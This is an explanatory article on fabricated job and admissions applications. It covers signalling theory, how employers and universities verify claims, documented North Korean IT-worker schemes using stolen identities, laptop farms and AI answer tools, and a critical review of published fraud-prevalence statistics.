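# Fabricated portfolios and credentials, and how institutions check them

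## What an application is supposed to prove

Application fraud is the use of false or borrowed evidence to win a job, a university place, a freelance contract or a professional licence. The evidence may be a forged degree, a portfolio of someone else's work, a reference from an invented manager, or an interview that another person attends. The practice is much older than artificial intelligence. In the early 1990s the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey advertised for an electrician with experience of the "Sontag connector", which does not exist. *Assessing Intentional Resume Deception* (Henle, Dineen and Duffy, 2017) reports that 170 people replied that they knew the device, and 55 of them claimed a certificate or licence to operate it.

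Inventing a line on a résumé has always been easy, but a well-argued letter, a working code sample or a plausible face on a video call used to take skill, time or an accomplice. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, has made all of these easy to produce. Most of the institutions that receive applications built their procedures on the assumption that they were hard to produce.

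### Four claims

An applicant makes up to four claims: identity (they are the person named on the form), authorship (they made the work), ability (they can do such work again), and certification (a particular institution examined and passed them). A freelancer who bids under a username and cites no qualifications claims little beyond authorship and ability.

A programmer applying for a remote job might send a scan of a computer science degree, a link to a portfolio of code and a letter from a former manager, then sit for an hour-long video interview. The degree supports the claim of certification. If the university confirms it, the employer knows that someone of that name completed the course. That is only weak evidence that the graduate can program today, and no evidence that the applicant is the graduate.

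The portfolio supports the claim that the applicant wrote the code, and it shows ability only if that claim is true. Repositories usually record a name beside each change, but programmers set that name on their own machines, so the record does little to stop someone who copies a project. The manager's letter also supports both authorship and ability, since the manager presumably watched the work happen. Its value depends on the manager being real and willing to stand by it. The Wharton economist Judd Kessler points out in Knowledge at Wharton that it hardly matters whether the manager used AI to write the letter, because the employer is relying on the manager's word, not the prose.

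The interview is evidence of identity if someone compares the face on the screen with a document, and of ability if the programmer solves problems live. It is the only one of the four items that can link the two. But if a friend attends in the programmer's place, the employer collects evidence of the friend's ability instead.

One claim can also be false while the others are true. A capable programmer may forge a degree, and a genuine graduate may be unable to code, so an employer who has confirmed one claim should still check the others.

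Third parties can confirm some of this evidence. A registrar can confirm a degree, and a former employer can confirm dates and a job title. GCheck, an American background-check company, observes that no such third-party record exists for a take-home assignment or an interview answer. The same is true of a cover letter. Employers trusted these things because weak candidates found them hard to produce.

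### Why effort was evidence

*Job Market Signaling* (1973), by the economist Michael Spence, gave this reasoning its standard form. Employers cannot see how productive a person will be before hiring them, and may not find out for some time afterwards, so Spence likened hiring to buying a lottery ticket. He divided the characteristics employers can see into "indices", which applicants cannot change at will, such as age, and "signals", which they can, such as education. Employers can judge ability from a signal only if it is harder for weaker candidates to produce.

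Suppose a tailored cover letter costs a strong candidate $5 of effort and a weak one $20, and that being taken for strong is worth $12 to either, perhaps through a better chance of an interview. A strong candidate who writes the letter comes out $7 ahead, while a weak one would end up $8 behind and so does not write. An employer who believes that letter writers are strong will find this confirmed with each hire. This holds even if the candidates are dishonest, because weak ones would lose by writing.

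If a chatbot cuts everyone's cost of writing a letter to ten cents, strong and weak candidates both gain $11.90 by writing one, so they all do. If half the applicants are strong, then half the letter writers are strong, and the employer learns nothing about a candidate's strength from the letter.

The letter works only if the prize is worth more than the letter costs a strong candidate and less than it costs a weak one. Suppose the chatbot had cut the weak candidate's cost only to $11 and left the strong candidate's at $5. The letter would still cost weak candidates more than twice as much, but they would write it anyway, for a profit of $1. In *When trusted signals collapse*, the cognitive scientist Tom Stafford borrows from evolutionary theory the rule that a signal survives only if it costs fakers more than it costs the honest. That difference in cost is necessary, but the $11 case shows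 that it is not sufficient.

Spence's own example uses education. There are two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to the employer. Reaching education level *y* costs the less productive group *y* and the more productive group *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached some threshold *y\** and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers stay below the threshold if 1 > 2 − *y\**, which means *y\** > 1. The more productive workers reach it if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, which means *y\** < 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts people perfectly, even though education in this example makes nobody better at the job. The signal fails if the threshold is below 1, because both groups reach it, or above 2, because neither does.

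Spence found another stable outcome, in which everyone acquires the signal and the employer learns nothing from it. Suppose the two groups are equal in size, and the employer pays 1.5, the average productivity, to anyone with at least 0.4 of education and 1 to anyone with less. A less productive worker who studies nets 1.1 and a more productive one nets 1.3. Both amounts are more than 1, so everybody studies. The employer's guess about average productivity is correct, so nobody has a reason to change. People keep acquiring the signal because going without it would look bad. Cover letters are in much the same position since chatbots arrived. Kessler describes them as a prerequisite that no longer sets anyone apart, and adds that they also used to show the candidate's interest in a particular job, since hours spent on one employer could not be spent on another.

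Field data support the theory. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) and *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) both found that the link between a well-tailored proposal and a worker's chances of being hired on Freelancer.com weakened sharply after AI writing tools arrived.

Losing a signal does not always make everyone worse off. In Spence's example with two equal groups, when signalling sorts workers by productivity, the less productive earn 1 and the more productive net less than 1.5 after the effort of signalling is subtracted. If nobody signalled, everyone would earn 1.5. Spence acknowledged that sorting also helps put the right people in the right jobs, a benefit the example leaves out.

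Letters vary in quality, and employers might respond to chatbots by expecting better ones. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models this response. AI saves weaker applicants more effort than it saves stronger ones, so over some range a weak applicant with AI can improve a letter with less effort than a strong applicant working by hand. A slightly better letter is then no evidence of a stronger applicant. Strong applicants may need to produce far more elaborate work to stand out, and the extra effort can outweigh what AI saved them. If standing out is not worth that effort, strong and weak applicants can end up submitting the same thing. In the model, employers can instead use a "hard signal", such as a supervised work trial, for which AI is a poor substitute. Vaccari assumes, but does not test, that strong applicants have their largest advantage there. Employers also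 have limited time for each applicant's trial.

### Five degrees of misrepresentation

Nobody in the $12 example lied. A weak candidate's chatbot-written letter may be accurate in every line, but the employer still loses the information that letters used to provide. Fraud is a separate problem, and it varies in severity.

| Degree | What the applicant does | The programmer's version | Claim that fails |
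|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing | Improves the wording of true statements | A chatbot tidies the grammar of the résumé | None |
| Exaggeration | Stretches something true | "Helped with" a database migration becomes "led" | Ability |
| Undisclosed help | Passes off as their own something that another person or an AI tool did | A chatbot writes the take-home test against the rules | Authorship |
| Fabrication | Invents the evidence | A degree never earned, a client who never existed | Certification, authorship or ability |
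| Impersonation | Puts another person in their place, or appears as someone else | A friend attends the interview | Identity |

The order runs roughly from mild to serious, though an exaggerated skill can do more damage than an invented hobby. Henle and colleagues also count omission, such as leaving out a job that ended in dismissal. Omission resembles exaggeration in that the statements are true but the picture they give is too flattering.

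Surveys often merge these degrees into one figure. The headline of GCheck's *The 2026 Trust in Hiring Report* (2026) is that 93% of job seekers are lying, but that is the share of 1,500 American respondents who admitted to at least one of thirteen behaviours. Those include exaggerating a skill (61%) and listing a qualification they had not earned (25%), but also removing graduation dates to hide their age (28%). Someone who removes a date therefore counts the same as someone who claims a fake degree. Henle and colleagues measured the categories separately in a sample of 194 business students, and found that 73% admitted some embellishment and 27% some fabrication. HRExaminer's *Resume Fraud Is Real*, a critique of such surveys, adds that many of the merged figures come from companies that sell a remedy for résumé fraud.

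A merged figure also can't be used to judge a check, because that requires the base rate, which is the share of all applicants who are fraudulent, and the number of false positives, which are honest applicants the check flags. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applicants are impostors, and a check catches all 10 but also flags 5% of everyone else. The employer then has a list of 10 impostors and about 50 honest people. Anyone who used 93% as the base rate instead of 1% would wrongly conclude that almost everyone on the list was an impostor.

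AI policies can blur the same distinctions. A rule against "using AI" covers both an applicant who uses it to correct commas and one who uses it to invent a job, but not one whose cousin wrote the essay. In May 2025, the AI company Anthropic was still asking candidates to agree not to use AI in their applications (Fortune, 2025). By July, Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) allowed candidates to refine their own first drafts with Claude, the company's chatbot. It barred them from using Claude to invent experience or, without permission, to complete take-home tests or answer questions in live interviews.

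Institutions mostly agree that applicants may use AI for minor help and may not use it to mislead, but they disagree about the uses in between. The British Civil Service's *Artificial intelligence and recruitment* lets candidates enhance an application with AI but not use it to give false or misleading information. The Judicial Appointments Commission's *Using artificial intelligence (AI)*, which covers the selection of judges in England and Wales, also forbids embellishment, and a breach may lead to disqualification. Universities tend to be stricter about the writing itself. The University of Notre Dame accepts help with spelling, grammar and brainstorming but not with drafting. Policies also differ on outlining. *A guide to using AI and ChatGPT with your personal statement*, from Britain's central admissions service, UCAS, recommends asking a chatbot for ways to structure the statement,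 whereas Caltech's *Undergraduate and Graduate Admissions AI Policy* lists relying on AI content for an outline as unethical, along with using AI to translate an essay from another language.

Universities and employers differ because a university reads an essay partly as a sample of the applicant's own voice, so it matters who wrote it, while an employer reading a résumé mainly wants to know whether the facts are true. GCheck advises employers to verify the claim and ignore the drafting tool, partly because suspicion of AI use in itself falls on people with disabilities and people writing in a second language. That advice is sound for a job title or a degree but helps little with an essay, which may contain no outside fact to verify. Caltech's rule on translation also burdens the same second-language applicants GCheck is concerned about. Institutions do agree on impersonation, and none lets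 another person sit an applicant's exam or interview.

### Who does the checking

Employers rely on recruiters and interviewers to judge applicants' ability, and pay outside screening companies to contact past employers and universities. GCheck, citing an industry association, reports that over 95% of employers do some background screening, but this can mean a criminal-records search and no call to a university. Under American law, an employer that plans to reject an applicant because of a screening company's report must first send the applicant a copy and allow time for a reply.

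Admissions offices rely more on a signed promise. Applicants who use the Common Application, a form shared by many American universities, certify that everything in it is their own work and factually true, and they risk expulsion if it is not. According to Brown University's *Integrity in the Application Process*, Brown asks school counsellors to confirm a few details for a small random sample of the admitted students who have chosen to enrol. In Britain, a verification team at UCAS looks for fraudulent applications, and its software compares personal statements for similar passages.

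Freelance platforms check identity and leave clients to judge the work. Upwork, for example, may ask a freelancer for a government document, a short video call or photo to match against the profile picture, or a code sent to their phone. These checks concern the freelancer's identity and location, not their ability to do the job.

Licensing bodies, such as medical and nursing boards, check the most. They typically ask for the degree record straight from the school and a pass in a supervised exam, and an employer can then look up the licence without repeating either step. But if a stand-in sat the exam, the licence is still genuine, and the board will confirm it to every later employer who checks.

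## How a false applicant is assembled

If a stand-in takes an applicant's licensing exam, the board will go on vouching for the applicant. Most other checks have a similar weakness because each tests one claim, so whoever builds a false applicant can prepare for them one at a time. The best-documented builders of false applicants work for North Korea. Its government places thousands of IT workers in remote jobs abroad under other people's names and takes an estimated 85–90% of what they earn, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026). American prosecutors have published the details of several cases, and private investigators have watched one group at work for months.

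American agencies were already describing the schemes in the Treasury Department's *Guidance on the Democratic People's Republic of Korea Information Technology Workers* (2022), six months before ChatGPT came out. Nobody knows exactly how much the schemes earn. *North Korean IT workers are stealing remote jobs and raking in billions* (Gerut, Fortune, 2026) cites a United Nations estimate of $250 million to $600 million a year, while the US Treasury put the figure for 2024 at nearly $800 million, as the law firm Baker McKenzie notes.

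### A real person's name

An invented person has no past for a background check to find, so the workers use real people's identities, sometimes without their knowledge. Kejia Wang, a New Jersey man who managed one of the larger schemes, ran a network that took identities from background-check databases and forged driving licences bearing the workers' photographs. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, ran a website where overseas workers could buy or rent stolen identities, and managed as many as 871 of them, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*. Some Americans knowingly rent out their own names for a share of the salary. Investigators told Gerut that victims and willing participants can be hard to tell apart, since some people who took part willingly later say that their identities were stolen.

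An applicant who uses another real person's name can pass a background check, the check that employers use most. In 2024 the cybersecurity company KnowBe4 hired a software engineer who had passed a background check, reference checks and four video interviews (Security Boulevard, *KnowBe4 Unknowingly Hired Fake North Korean IT Worker*, 2024). The name on the background check belonged to a real American he was impersonating.

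Documents have to connect the borrowed name to the new face, and forgers are often careless with them. *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers*, by the security company Huntress, describes the documents of five suspected North Korean workers whom the company identified at its partner organisations in 2026. Three worked for an Australian healthcare organisation and posed as Chinese. Two of these supplied passports issued one day apart in the same city, gave addresses on the same street, and sent photographs of the passports taken eight minutes apart on the same model of phone. Their electricity bills came from a cheap online template and contained misspelt words.

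A fourth worker had a job in financial services. The fifth, apparently a sales or marketing employee, had better identity papers. Every identification number was valid, but someone had replaced the photograph. The name and date of birth matched those of a person whose online police mugshot showed a different face. Huntress found the fifth worker only by searching its clients' computers for equipment it had seen in the financial services case.

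Forgers could swap a face with an image editor long before generative AI, which has mainly made the job quicker. They still need a real person's details, and to pass the strictest checks they may also need that person to take part.

### Résumé, portfolio and references

AI has changed the written application more than any other stage. In June 2025 a supposed AI architect from Florida applied for a remote job at Nisos, an American investigations firm. According to Nisos' *From Red Flags to Laptop Farms*, his résumé repeated the wording of the job advertisement and claimed experience with tools years before they existed. Nisos also found other résumés of his online that gave different accounts of his background. One would expect these mistakes from someone who asks a chatbot for a career to match an advertisement and does not check the result. Nisos (2026) concluded that AI had written the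 résumé.

Nisos' *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation* describes how the company's investigators played along with his application for several months and learned how his group worked. Between December 2024 and September 2025, the group's 22 operatives sent 166,893 applications, which led to more than 21,600 interviews and 76 job offers, according to SecurityBrief, a technology news site. Each operative therefore averaged about 25 applications a day.

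About one application in eight won an interview, so employers' first screening barely slowed the group. Interviews were far harder, and only about one in 285 produced an offer. (Nisos gives this figure, 0.35%, as the success rate of applications, but the counts show that it is the rate for interviews. Fewer than 0.05% of applications succeeded.) Some of these interviews were presumably later rounds for the same job, but at half an hour each they would still take more than 140 hours per offer. Applications had become so easy to produce that the group could let nearly all of them fail, and most of its effort to get hired went into talking to employers.

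People still submit some of the applications. The FBI reports that North Korean workers pay freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to apply by hand to as many openings as possible in a set period.

A chatbot can write a career history in seconds, but it can't create an online account with ten years of ordinary use. So the workers pay to use other people's social media and professional networking accounts, which often hold years of genuine activity. Recorded Future, a separate security company, also reports evidence of account renting and identity brokers in *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations*. A portfolio is easier to fake, but the applicant may have to explain it. Nisos later reported that when it asked its applicant to demonstrate earlier work live on screen, he said he had connection problems and ended the call.

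Members of the group acted as one another's references. An operative using one false name would confirm that another invented person had worked for him. Nisos found that some of these invented people served as references and emergency contacts for several candidates. Computer scientists call the general method a Sybil attack, in which one party creates many identities that vouch for one another. An employer who calls one of these references reaches a real person who is ready to answer questions.

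### The interview

A hidden answer tool is software that listens to an interviewer's questions, has a chatbot write replies and displays them in a see-through window over the video call, so the candidate can read them while appearing to look at the interviewer. The Nisos group used ChatGPT in this way, and its members practised their accents with training apps. Accents may matter less in future. At a UN meeting in January 2026, Evan Gordenker of the security company Palo Alto Networks described software that turned a North Korean accent into an American-sounding one during live interviews.

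Nisos's interviewers noticed the Florida applicant's eyes moving as if he were reading. In the second interview, they asked how "Hurricane George" had affected his home. No such hurricane had just hit Florida; the name came from a 1998 storm. He replied that the property had seen only "minor rain and wind".

Anyone who lived in Florida would have been puzzled by the question. Nisos took the answer as confirmation that he was getting his replies from AI. That is plausible, since a chatbot asked about a hurricane's effects may answer as if there had been one, but a person bluffing without software might have said the same thing. His answer was better evidence that he did not live in Florida, and an American stand-in who did live there would have passed.

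North Korean workers increasingly hire such stand-ins. In a joint warning issued on 31 July 2026, which the FBI published as *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, reported that these proxies now help to open accounts, attend job interviews and even meet clients in person to win their trust. In some interviews that Nisos studied, an American appeared on camera while an operative elsewhere supplied the technical answers.

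A false applicant can still get through an in-person identity check. In 2024 Michael Barnhart, an investigator at the security company DTEX, and his colleagues set up a front company and advertised jobs. One applicant said he came from Austin, Texas, but seemed to know little about life in Texas. The investigators told him to come in for an identity check, expecting him to disappear. Instead a young man who had not been on the video calls arrived with his own genuine government identification, signed the paperwork and passed. He later told Fortune that someone had stolen his identity and that he knew of no scheme. The investigators knew he was a different person, but an employer who looked just at his papers would have learned only that a man of that name existed.

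The FBI says these workers are hiring more helpers because employers and police have become better at catching them. Americans have appeared on camera, taken drug tests and given fingerprints for the workers. Nisos found payments of $300 for completing a drug screening, and says recruiters for the scheme often looked for people in financial distress.

### The first day

A remote employee usually receives a company laptop, and the employer can see roughly where it connects to the internet. The workers therefore need an address in the right country, with someone there to receive the machine and keep it running. A house that holds many such laptops, each controlled from abroad, is called a laptop farm. According to the Justice Department, for example, employers sent laptops for "Andrew M." to the Nashville home of a man named Knoot, who installed software that let a North Korean in China use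 them while appearing to work from Nashville.

Nisos followed one of these deliveries. The Florida applicant asked for his laptop to be sent to an address that was not on his résumé and had no connection to the real Floridian whose identity he was using. Nisos sent a specially prepared laptop, and its camera showed what looked like a closet full of devices. About 40 devices were on the network there, and 20 of them belonged to the laptop farm. Each remotely controlled laptop represented a supposed employee at a different company.

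Laptop farms appear to be getting smaller. Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman whose case was among the first to reach sentencing, kept 90 laptops in her home. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that federal agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas in September 2026 and seized 187 laptops and other devices. That average of fewer than five devices per home fits the FBI's observation that the workers now spread their machines over more addresses so that they lose fewer in a single raid.

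KnowBe4 caught its false engineer at this stage, but only because he began loading malware as soon as his company Mac arrived, which set off its security software. A quieter worker might have lasted much longer. Huntress notes that these workers often do the job they were hired to do.

### Who does the work, and who gets paid

The person on the payroll may do none of the work. Nisos describes three arrangements. In the first, an American is the visible employee while a North Korean operative does the work, and they usually split the salary equally. In the second, the operative fills both roles and keeps the whole salary. In the third, the operative is the visible employee and pays a cheaper freelancer to do the work. The FBI reports that the third arrangement is spreading, with freelancers mainly in Pakistan, India and Nigeria working for a fraction of the salary. Employers may then be unable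 to tell that North Korea is involved.

The wages have to get from a legitimate employer to a sanctioned state, so the worker often gives the employer the bank account of a third party, who forwards the money and keeps a fee. Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, who are not related, set up shell companies with no staff or operations to make the workers look like employees of real American businesses. The companies' accounts took in millions of dollars, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The Wangs and four other American helpers received nearly $700,000, less than 14% of the proceeds.

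The main sentences so far are these:

| Person | Role | Employers deceived | Identities | Proceeds | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | Ran a laptop farm in Arizona | 309 | 68 stolen | $17.1 million | 102 months |
| Kejia Wang | Managed a network of laptop hosts | More than 100 | At least 80 stolen | More than $5 million | 108 months |
| Zhenxing Wang | Hosted laptops in the same scheme | As above | As above | As above | 92 months |
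| Oleksandr Didenko | Supplied identities and paid laptop hosts | 40 | Up to 871 managed | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | 60 months |

The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) gives Chapman's prison term, and Fox News gives the number of stolen identities in her case. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that Didenko sent a computer to Chapman's house in late 2023 at a customer's request. So the suppliers traded with one another, and a worker could get a name from one and an address from another.

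In October 2026 prosecutors charged two more Americans, Michael James Bostelle and Juan Cecilio Pena Carrillo, over a scheme that they say earned more than $3 million and victimized more than 70 companies (Justice Department, 2026). Proceeds averaged about $43,000 per company, compared with about $50,000 in the Wangs' case and about $55,000 in Chapman's. A full-time American software developer would normally earn any of these amounts in well under a year, which suggests that many of the jobs were short or part-time.

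Besides wages, the companies in the Wang case lost at least $3 million to legal fees, network repairs and other damage, and one overseas conspirator copied export-controlled files from a California defence contractor. People whose names are used can be left with tax records for jobs they never held. The young man from the Texas identity check told Fortune he had found ten such jobs, going back to when he was 19.

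### What the warning signs pick up

The eleven governments published two lists of warning signs in July 2026. They advised operators of freelance platforms to look for several accounts opened with one identity document, a payment account in a different name, one account used from many internet addresses within a short time, implausibly long hours, and users who review themselves. They advised employers to be wary of a contractor who refuses video calls, charges less than the market rate, asks for cryptocurrency, or seems to be a different person at different times of day, or whose face does not match the photo ID or whose video looks manipulated. Manipulated video includes deepfakes, which are video or audio generated or altered by AI to misrepresent a person's face or voice.

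Most of these signs come from the division of labour, in which several people share one account or one person runs several, and the money has to be sent in someone else's name. AI does little to hide this, but it does help with language. The governments list clumsy, machine-translated profiles as a sign, but add that large language models can now produce convincing profiles.

All of these signs also occur among honest people. A freelancer may share a bank account with a spouse, and many remote employees use software that hides their location for privacy. Huntress therefore treats such software as suspicious only when combined with other evidence, such as working hours. In the Australian case, less than half of the three workers' activity fell within expected business hours, and their activity peaked at 9 a.m. North Korean time. The FBI says that no single indicator is reliable and warns that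 aggressive controls carry an unusually high risk of false positives. Even blocking names from earlier cases can shut out the real people whose identities the workers stole.

Judging by appearance is even worse. In Korea Daily's *Stolen IDs and laptop farms*, an interviewer named Kim recalls three applicants whose names he associated with white men but who all turned out on video to be Asian. He said nothing, for fear of racial profiling. Many Asian Americans have names like these, so the mismatch was weak evidence of fraud. Asking about their previous jobs would have been fairer and more informative.

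### The ordinary cheat

Most people who cheat in an interview presumably have no broker, laptop farm or shell company. A programmer might apply under her own name, with a real degree, and run a hidden answer tool during the technical interview. Her identity documents and referees would be real, the laptop would go to her home, and her salary would go into her own account. Of the warning signs on the governments' lists, only her eye movements might give her away. The hurricane question wouldn't expose her either, because she lives where she says she does.

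The programmer's deception is nearly the reverse of the North Korean workers'. The governments describe those workers as often highly skilled, and their employers are mainly mistaken about who they are. The programmer's employer knows who she is but may be wrong about her ability, so an unexpected technical question or a request to explain her own code tests her better than any document. Poor work may expose her after she starts, though this is less likely if the job lets her use the AI tools that got her through the interview.

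A candidate who sends a friend to the interview has genuine papers and needs one accomplice for an hour or so, but his face and voice won't match the friend's on the first day. The switch can go unnoticed because in a large company the interviewer may never meet the new employee, and in a remote job the camera can stay off. It would be much easier to catch if the employer kept a photograph from the interview.

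### How far the North Korean case generalises

The FBI knows of no country other than North Korea that has organised this kind of fraud at state level and drawn on technical talent nationwide. Few private groups could pay for hundreds of interviews per job offer, or would want to. Much of the apparatus also exists because sanctions bar North Koreans from taking these jobs openly, whereas someone with the right to work in the country has little reason to pay for a laptop farm.

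The published evidence overrepresents some kinds of case. Prosecutors have mostly convicted helpers whom American police could reach, while most of the North Korean workers live abroad. Nisos, Huntress, DTEX and Recorded Future all sell protection against threats like the ones they describe, and they see the cases in which something looked wrong. Attribution is also uncertain. Nisos links the group it describes to North Korea with only "moderate confidence", and Huntress calls the five workers in its report suspected or likely North Korean workers.

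The targets are no longer only American technology companies. Huntress's cases include jobs in healthcare and sales, and *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm* (Park, 2026) reports that South Korean police disclosed their first suspected case in October 2026, a developer hired by a private South Korean company in 2025. All of these jobs could be done remotely, whereas a hospital would meet new ward nurses in person every day.

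Other people can reuse parts of the scheme more easily than the whole. Brokers who sell identities and freelancers who sit interviews for a fee have no obvious reason to serve only North Koreans, and an applicant can use a hidden answer tool without any organisation. A university or licensing board has no work laptops to send to a laptop farm, but it can still receive references from people who do not exist, or examine a stand-in.

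## How common the fraud is

An employer deciding whether a check is worth paying for needs to know how common fraud is among its applicants. Published figures range from 0.15% to 93%. Some of that spread is real, since remote programming jobs attract impostors who don't apply for most other jobs, but more of it comes from differences in method. Some surveys asked applicants what they had done, others asked recruiters what they had seen, and a few studies counted the fraud in a batch of applications. Nearly all the figures come from companies that sell hiring software, résumé software or checks.

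### What applicants admit

The American research and advisory company Gartner (2025) surveyed 3,000 job candidates in the second quarter of 2025, and 6% admitted to interview fraud, defined as posing as someone else in an interview or having someone else pose as them. The figure excludes milder forms of deception. An earlier Gartner survey found 7%, according to Greenhouse's *Mitigate rising candidate fraud through identity verification* (2026), so the two surveys show no growth.

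The 6% is a share of people, but an employer needs to know what share of interviews involve an impostor. If every candidate attended thirty interviews and the 6% each cheated in one, impostors would appear in 0.2% of interviews.

About 25% of the 1,500 applicants in GCheck's 2026 survey admitted using an AI avatar of themselves in a virtual interview, according to The HR Digest. That is about four times Gartner's figure, for what sounds like a rarer act. Careless answers may explain part of the gap. GCheck found its respondents through Pollfish, an online survey platform, and people who answer online surveys sometimes click without reading. If one respondent in ten ticked boxes at random, that would add about five points to the result for any rare behaviour. It would barely change the 61% who admitted exaggerating their expertise, but the same rate of random answers in Gartner's survey could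 account for most of its 6%.

Loose survey wording probably explains more. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, found in 2025 that 36% of American job seekers had used AI to alter their "appearance, voice, or background" in video interviews. That 36% includes anyone who used AI only to blur their background. Of those who had altered something, 59% wanted to look more professional and 37% wanted to hide physical appearance and identity traits, perhaps to avoid discrimination.

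Figures for résumés have the same problem. *Fabricated and misleading jobseeker info is eroding HR confidence* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the résumé-software company resume.io found that 21.5% of job seekers had lied on a résumé in the past year, most often by inflating a job title (5.5%) or exaggerating a skill (5.3%). In GCheck's *Careerfishing Explained*, 59% admitted inflating the scope of a past role and 41% admitted listing skills they could not perform. Presumably, many people who admit to stretching a job description would not call it a lie. GCheck also found that 27% had listed fake references, which is much more serious and harder to attribute to wording.

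In a Greenhouse survey of 2,200 job seekers, 28% had used AI to generate fake work samples, according to UNLEASH (2025), a news site for HR managers. Greenhouse's *Fighting bias, bots and burnout* (2026) describes the respondents as active job seekers in the United States, Britain and Ireland. Gartner's survey of 3,290 candidates in late 2024 suggests a lower number. In that survey, 39% had used AI in an application, and 36% of those had used it to generate text for a writing sample, which is 14% of all candidates. By the same arithmetic, 11% had used it to answer assessment questions. Some of these candidates may have had permission.

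Applicants can also hide what they did. *Integration of Large Language Models in Personal Statements for Neurosurgical Residency Applications* describes an anonymous survey of medical graduates who had just been interviewed for specialist training at two American institutions. Of the 85 invited, 35 replied. Among those, 26% said they had used AI for minor edits, and none said it had written major portions of their statements. Applicants who had broken a rule had the most reason not to reply.

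### What checks find

Counts of detected fraud don't depend on people admitting to it, but they miss the fraud that no one caught. The largest published count of interviews comes from Enroly, a platform that handles international students' admission for universities. For the January 2025 intake, it examined about 20,000 "credibility interviews", which test whether an overseas applicant is a genuine student. According to The PIE News' *Deepfaking emerges as “growing reality” in student interviews* (2025), 1.3% of them, or roughly 260, involved outright deception. Lip-syncing, in which the candidate presumably mouths along while someone else speaks, accounted for 0.6%, deepfakes for 0.15% and outside help for 0.1%.

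Those three kinds add up to 0.85%. Enroly also mentions impersonation but gives no figure for it, so some of the remaining 90 or so cases may involve stand-ins who didn't disguise their faces. There were only about 30 deepfakes, and chance alone could easily have made that 20 or 40. BUILA's *Deepfaking emerges as “small but growing” trend in student interviews* notes that Enroly had found none in the previous September's intake. Deepfakes may have become more common, or Enroly may have become better at spotting them.

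Pindrop, an American company that sells tools for detecting fake voices and video, found a rate about nine times Enroly's 1.3%. Its recruiters had noticed odd sounds in remote interviews, so it advertised for a senior back-end developer and scanned the candidates with its own technology. Morse (2025) reports in *Job applicants are using deepfake AI to trick recruiters* that about 100 of the 827 applications, or about 12%, came from people using fake identities. The figure covers all fake identities, most of which may not have involved a deepfake. It also comes from a single vacancy, of the kind that North Korean workers look for, at a company that already suspected a problem and sells tools to detect it.

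The figure from Pindrop's chief executive is a share of applications, and a few people can send a great many. This is a reason to doubt his argument that if his company is a target, everybody is. In the North Korean group that Nisos watched, each operative sent about 7,600 applications in under a year. Suppose 1,000 people are looking for remote programming work. One is such an operative, and the other 999 are honest and send 50 applications each. The operative is 0.1% of the applicants but sends 13% of the applications. Employers who advertise such jobs do have to read the fake applications, but they can infer very little from the 13% about how honest programmers are.

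The best count for documents comes from Qualification Check, a company that verifies qualifications for British universities. Just over 4% of its checks in 2025 found fraud, according to Times Higher Education's *Admissions fraudsters ‘targeting crunch points in cycle’* (2026). The rate was 6.65% for undergraduate applications and 2.39% for postgraduate ones. Forged documents made up 40% of the cases, or about 1.6% of all checks. In other cases the institution had no record of the applicant, or had awarded a lower grade than the one on the form.

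These rates cover only the documents that universities chose to send for checking. If staff send the ones that look odd, the rate among all applicants is lower. The company's chief executive, Ed Hall, thinks that more checking and the difficulty of verifying school transcripts may partly explain the higher rate at undergraduate level. He also says that some agents inflate grades without the applicant's knowledge.

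The accounting firm EY analysed over a million pre-employment screenings in India, but a July 2026 article about its findings from SHRM, a professional body for HR managers, does not give the share that failed. The article reports that in healthcare, 96% of fraud incidents involved people who had held a job before, and that in IT, 45% of flagged candidates were secretly holding a second job. Both figures are shares of the people who were caught, so neither shows how common fraud is among all candidates.

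Growth rates are no more reliable. SHRM cites a Pindrop report that deepfake fraud attempts rose by 1,300% in 2024, from one a month to seven a day, but that would be a rise of more than 20,000%. *The State of Hiring Fraud 2026*, from the careers site The Interview Guys, repeats the 1,300% as a figure for hiring fraud, though SHRM's account doesn't limit it to hiring.

### What recruiters report

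Most headlines about fake applicants come from surveys of people who hire. Resume Genius, which makes résumé-building software, surveyed American hiring managers and team members on Pollfish in June 2026, and 17% said they had caught a candidate using a deepfake in a video interview. The write-up gives a sample of 1,500, but its methods note gives a target of 1,000. Morse reports the same 17% from a Resume Genius survey in March 2025. Software Finder's *How AI Is Affecting Trust in Hiring* (2025) gives 15% for face-swapping and 17% for altered or cloned voices, and SHRM reports Greenhouse's 2025 figure as 18%.

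These figures give the share of recruiters who have ever met a deepfake candidate. They don't mean that about one candidate in six is a deepfake, because a recruiter who has held hundreds of interviews is counted after a single case. NextShark made a similar mistake when it covered Software Finder's survey of 874 HR professionals, writing that fraudulent submissions included AI-generated portfolios "in 51% of cases". *Hiring professionals back 'live-only' interviews to prevent AI-aided candidates*, in Human Resources Director, correctly gives the 51% as the share of hiring professionals who had come across such a portfolio.

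The more interviews a recruiter holds, the more likely they are to meet at least one fraud. If a fraction *p* of interviews are fraudulent, the chance that all of *n* interviews are genuine is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one fraud is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At Enroly's deepfake rate of 0.15%, a recruiter who holds 100 interviews has a 14% chance of meeting at least one deepfake.

| Interviews held | Chance of meeting at least one fraud if 0.15% of interviews are fraudulent | If 1.3% are | If 6% are |
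|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 23% | 71% |
| 100 | 14% | 73% | Over 99% |
| 500 | 53% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

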